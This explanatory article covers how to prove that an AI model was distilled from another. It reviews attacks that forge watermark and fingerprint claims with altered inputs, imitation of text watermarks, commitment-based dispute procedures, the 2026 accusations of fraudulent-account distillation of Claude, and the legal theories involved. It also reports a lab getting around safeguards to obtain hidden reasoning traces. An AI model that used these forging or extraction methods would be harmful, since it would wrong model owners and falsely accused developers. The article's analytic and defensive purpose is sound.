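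One of their targets was Amazon's Rekognition service, which detects features of faces. They knew nothing about its training data or architecture, yet Rekognition gave the registered answer for about 68% of 100 altered photographs. The false claim would have succeeded even at the strictest threshold they considered for Adi and colleagues' kind of watermark, which was 59%. Preparing the photographs took about nine minutes, not counting the time to train a few helper models. The attack also worked against DAWN in most of their tests, because the accuser can simply assert that the altered inputs came from a customer.

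*FIT-Print* (2025), a paper on fingerprinting, finds a similar weakness in methods that leave the model unaltered. After the paper's attack, independent models looked about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more similar.

Liu and colleagues didn't test distributed watermarks, and their attack doesn't carry over directly, because a distributed watermark is tested on ordinary queries and the key determines what counts as a match. But an accuser could prepare a bad key in the same way, by trying many keys on public models to find one of the rare ones that flag far too many clean models. The accuser could then register that key with a genuine date and wait for competitors to release similar models. An honest owner might also draw such a key by chance.

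*DITTO* (2025) shows that a third party can learn a service's mark from its outputs and imitate it in text from another model. A model trained on the imitations could then test positive without having been trained on the service's outputs. *DualGuard* (2025) chooses between two versions of a mark according to the content, which can be used to detect when someone has turned harmless marked text into something malicious. This helps a company that is blamed for text it didn't write, but it doesn't settle where a suspect model's training data came from.

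### Registering the key and appointing a judge

An owner can commit to a key without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash of it in a dated public record. Later the owner shows the key to a judge, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. For a distributed watermark, the commitment should also cover the scoring method, the threshold and the way of choosing test questions. Otherwise an accuser could adjust any of these after seeing the suspect model.

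The record must also show how many keys the owner registered, because an owner who registers 1,000 and reveals only the best one is still choosing the key after the fact. If the owner may use any of them, the judge should multiply the p-value by 1,000.

The judge could help generate the key to stop an owner from deliberately choosing a bad one. The owner commits to a secret number, the judge then publishes a random one, and the key is a hash of both. The owner can't control the result, and nobody else can compute the key until the owner reveals the secret number. Liu and colleagues similarly propose that the judge generate triggers instead of the accuser. They also suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject any claim whose test flags all of them. For a distributed watermark, models released before the owner first used the key would be good controls, because they can't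 have learned from text marked with it.

DAWN already includes a detailed procedure for disputes. Szyller and colleagues have the owner publish a hash of the model, followed by a hash of each customer's altered queries and answers. In a dispute, the owner gives the originals to a judge in confidence, along with a link to the suspect service. The judge then does the following:

1. Check that the originals match the published hashes, and that the owner registered the model before the watermark.
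2. Send the altered queries to the suspect and count how many of the wrong answers it repeats.
3. Run the owner's model on the same queries to confirm that the altered answers differ from its real ones.

The judge has to keep everything confidential and run the test as specified. Szyller and colleagues suggest that a program in protected hardware could be the judge instead of a person. A company that disputes the result can give the judge its own model. The company wins if the judge finds that this is the model behind the service and that the company registered it before the owner registered theirs.

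The test can be very strong if the owner hasn't selected the evidence. With 256 classes and 70 altered answers, a suspect that guesses at random has a chance of less than $2^{-64}$ of repeating even a fifth of them. This calculation doesn't hold for adversarial examples, because the suspect's answers to them aren't random guesses. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that customers sign their queries so that the owner can't alter them later. Signing every query would be burdensome, and the owner could still get a friendly customer to submit prepared queries.

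The rule about dates doesn't help a company that trained its model independently but a year after the owner, because it has no earlier registration to show. Dates can establish which model came first, but not whether the later one is a copy. Against a claim based on a distributed watermark, the company needs a different defence, such as training records, a test with a fresh set of decoy keys, or evidence that public data contained the mark.

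### The evidence offered in 2026

The main public accusations of 2026 began with who had collected a model's answers, rather than with a test of a suspected copy. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking the accounts to the lab |
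|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers, shared payment methods, synchronised traffic |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the lab's product plans |

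Anthropic also used IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same activity on their platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't mention a watermark in Claude's answers in this account. It mentions "behavioral fingerprinting", which means recognising suspicious patterns in customers' requests, not testing a competitor's model. It announced a text watermark for future models almost six months later, in August. Anthropic could have used an undisclosed watermark earlier, but its published case doesn't rely on one.

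Anthropic made another accusation in June, when it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, according to ClawBeat, it was accusing seven labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation.

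On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, it accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. The press coverage again describes evidence about traffic. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies list the models each company targeted and explain how it disguised its requests. CyberScoop describes systems that routed millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. For most of that period, a watermark test might have been possible only for text from Google, whose Gemini chatbot already used SynthID-Text. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a watermark for its models' text.

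China rejects the accusations. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called a similar White House memo from April "pure slander". Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, argues that the claims are meant to hold back Chinese competitors and that distillation is common throughout the industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published by the state-owned Global Times).

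Account records can show who collected the answers, but they don't directly show that a model learned from them. A company might collect answers to evaluate its own model, for example, although 13 million exchanges would be a lot for that. Because a watermark can show that a model learned from marked text but not who collected it, an owner with both kinds of evidence has a much better case, especially if the mark is strongest on the subjects the suspicious accounts asked about.

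A text watermark might still have missed much of the copying that Anthropic described. MiniMax's accounts concentrated on coding and tool use, which leave few free choices of wording to mark. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers, and if a student trains only on grades, its training data contains none of the teacher's marked sentences. A watermark had a better chance with DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step explanations, which produce the kind of long text that worked well in *TextSeal* and *Watermark Basins*.

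### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

Even if the owner proves every factual claim, the copier may not have acted unlawfully. That depends on the country, the terms of service and how the copier obtained the text.

A contract claim is the most straightforward. Anthropic accuses the three labs of violating its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Using fake accounts can break such terms whether or not anyone trains a model. If the terms also forbid training a competing model, a watermark in the competitor's model is evidence of that breach. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. A company that trained its model on a public dataset, or on transcripts bought from a reseller, may never have accepted the terms. The owner would then have to bring the claim against the reseller or find another legal basis, such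 as that the company induced the reseller to break its contract.

Copyright law is less likely to help the model's owner. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that learning from an AI system's answers may not infringe copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author, so text that a model writes on its own has no copyright to infringe. Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its text, and that copyright doesn't protect ideas, systems or methods of operation.

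That argument allows some exceptions. A person who substantially edits a model's answer may have rights in the result, and in 2023 a Beijing court recognised a user's copyright in an AI-generated image because of the choices the user had made. In both cases, the rights would normally belong to the user, not the company that runs the model. Watermarking doesn't change who holds the rights, and Anthropic states that its mark does not indicate ownership or authorship.

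Trade secret law could protect the model even if its answers have no copyright. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret, and the other side must have acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. Misrepresentation counts as improper means, but reverse engineering doesn't. A copier would argue that the owner shows the answers to every paying customer, and that learning how a product behaves by using it is reverse engineering. The owner would reply that using fake accounts is misrepresentation, and that the secret is the model's capability as a whole, which no single answer reveals.

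A US federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about data in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). It held that using a bot to collect a very large number of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone was free to look up individual quotes. The comparison may not hold for model copying, because a capability that a student model has learned from answers is harder to identify than a database.

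The owner's position is probably stronger for reasoning that the service hides, because the owner can point to something it deliberately kept secret. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its safeguards to obtain reasoning traces, which OpenAI doesn't normally show to customers. Anthropic likewise accuses Moonshot AI of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. But if the owner left the hidden reasoning unmarked to protect its quality, a watermark test can't show that the copier obtained it.

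Some people argue for government action without relying on any of these rights. An article in Just Security calls the campaigns "industrial-scale theft", but its case for action rests mainly on national security, because the extracted capabilities could reach China's military and intelligence services. Karim asks instead what exactly has been stolen when one model learns from another's answers. A government that accepts the security argument could restrict access or impose sanctions without waiting for a court to answer that question, and might act on weaker evidence than a court would require.
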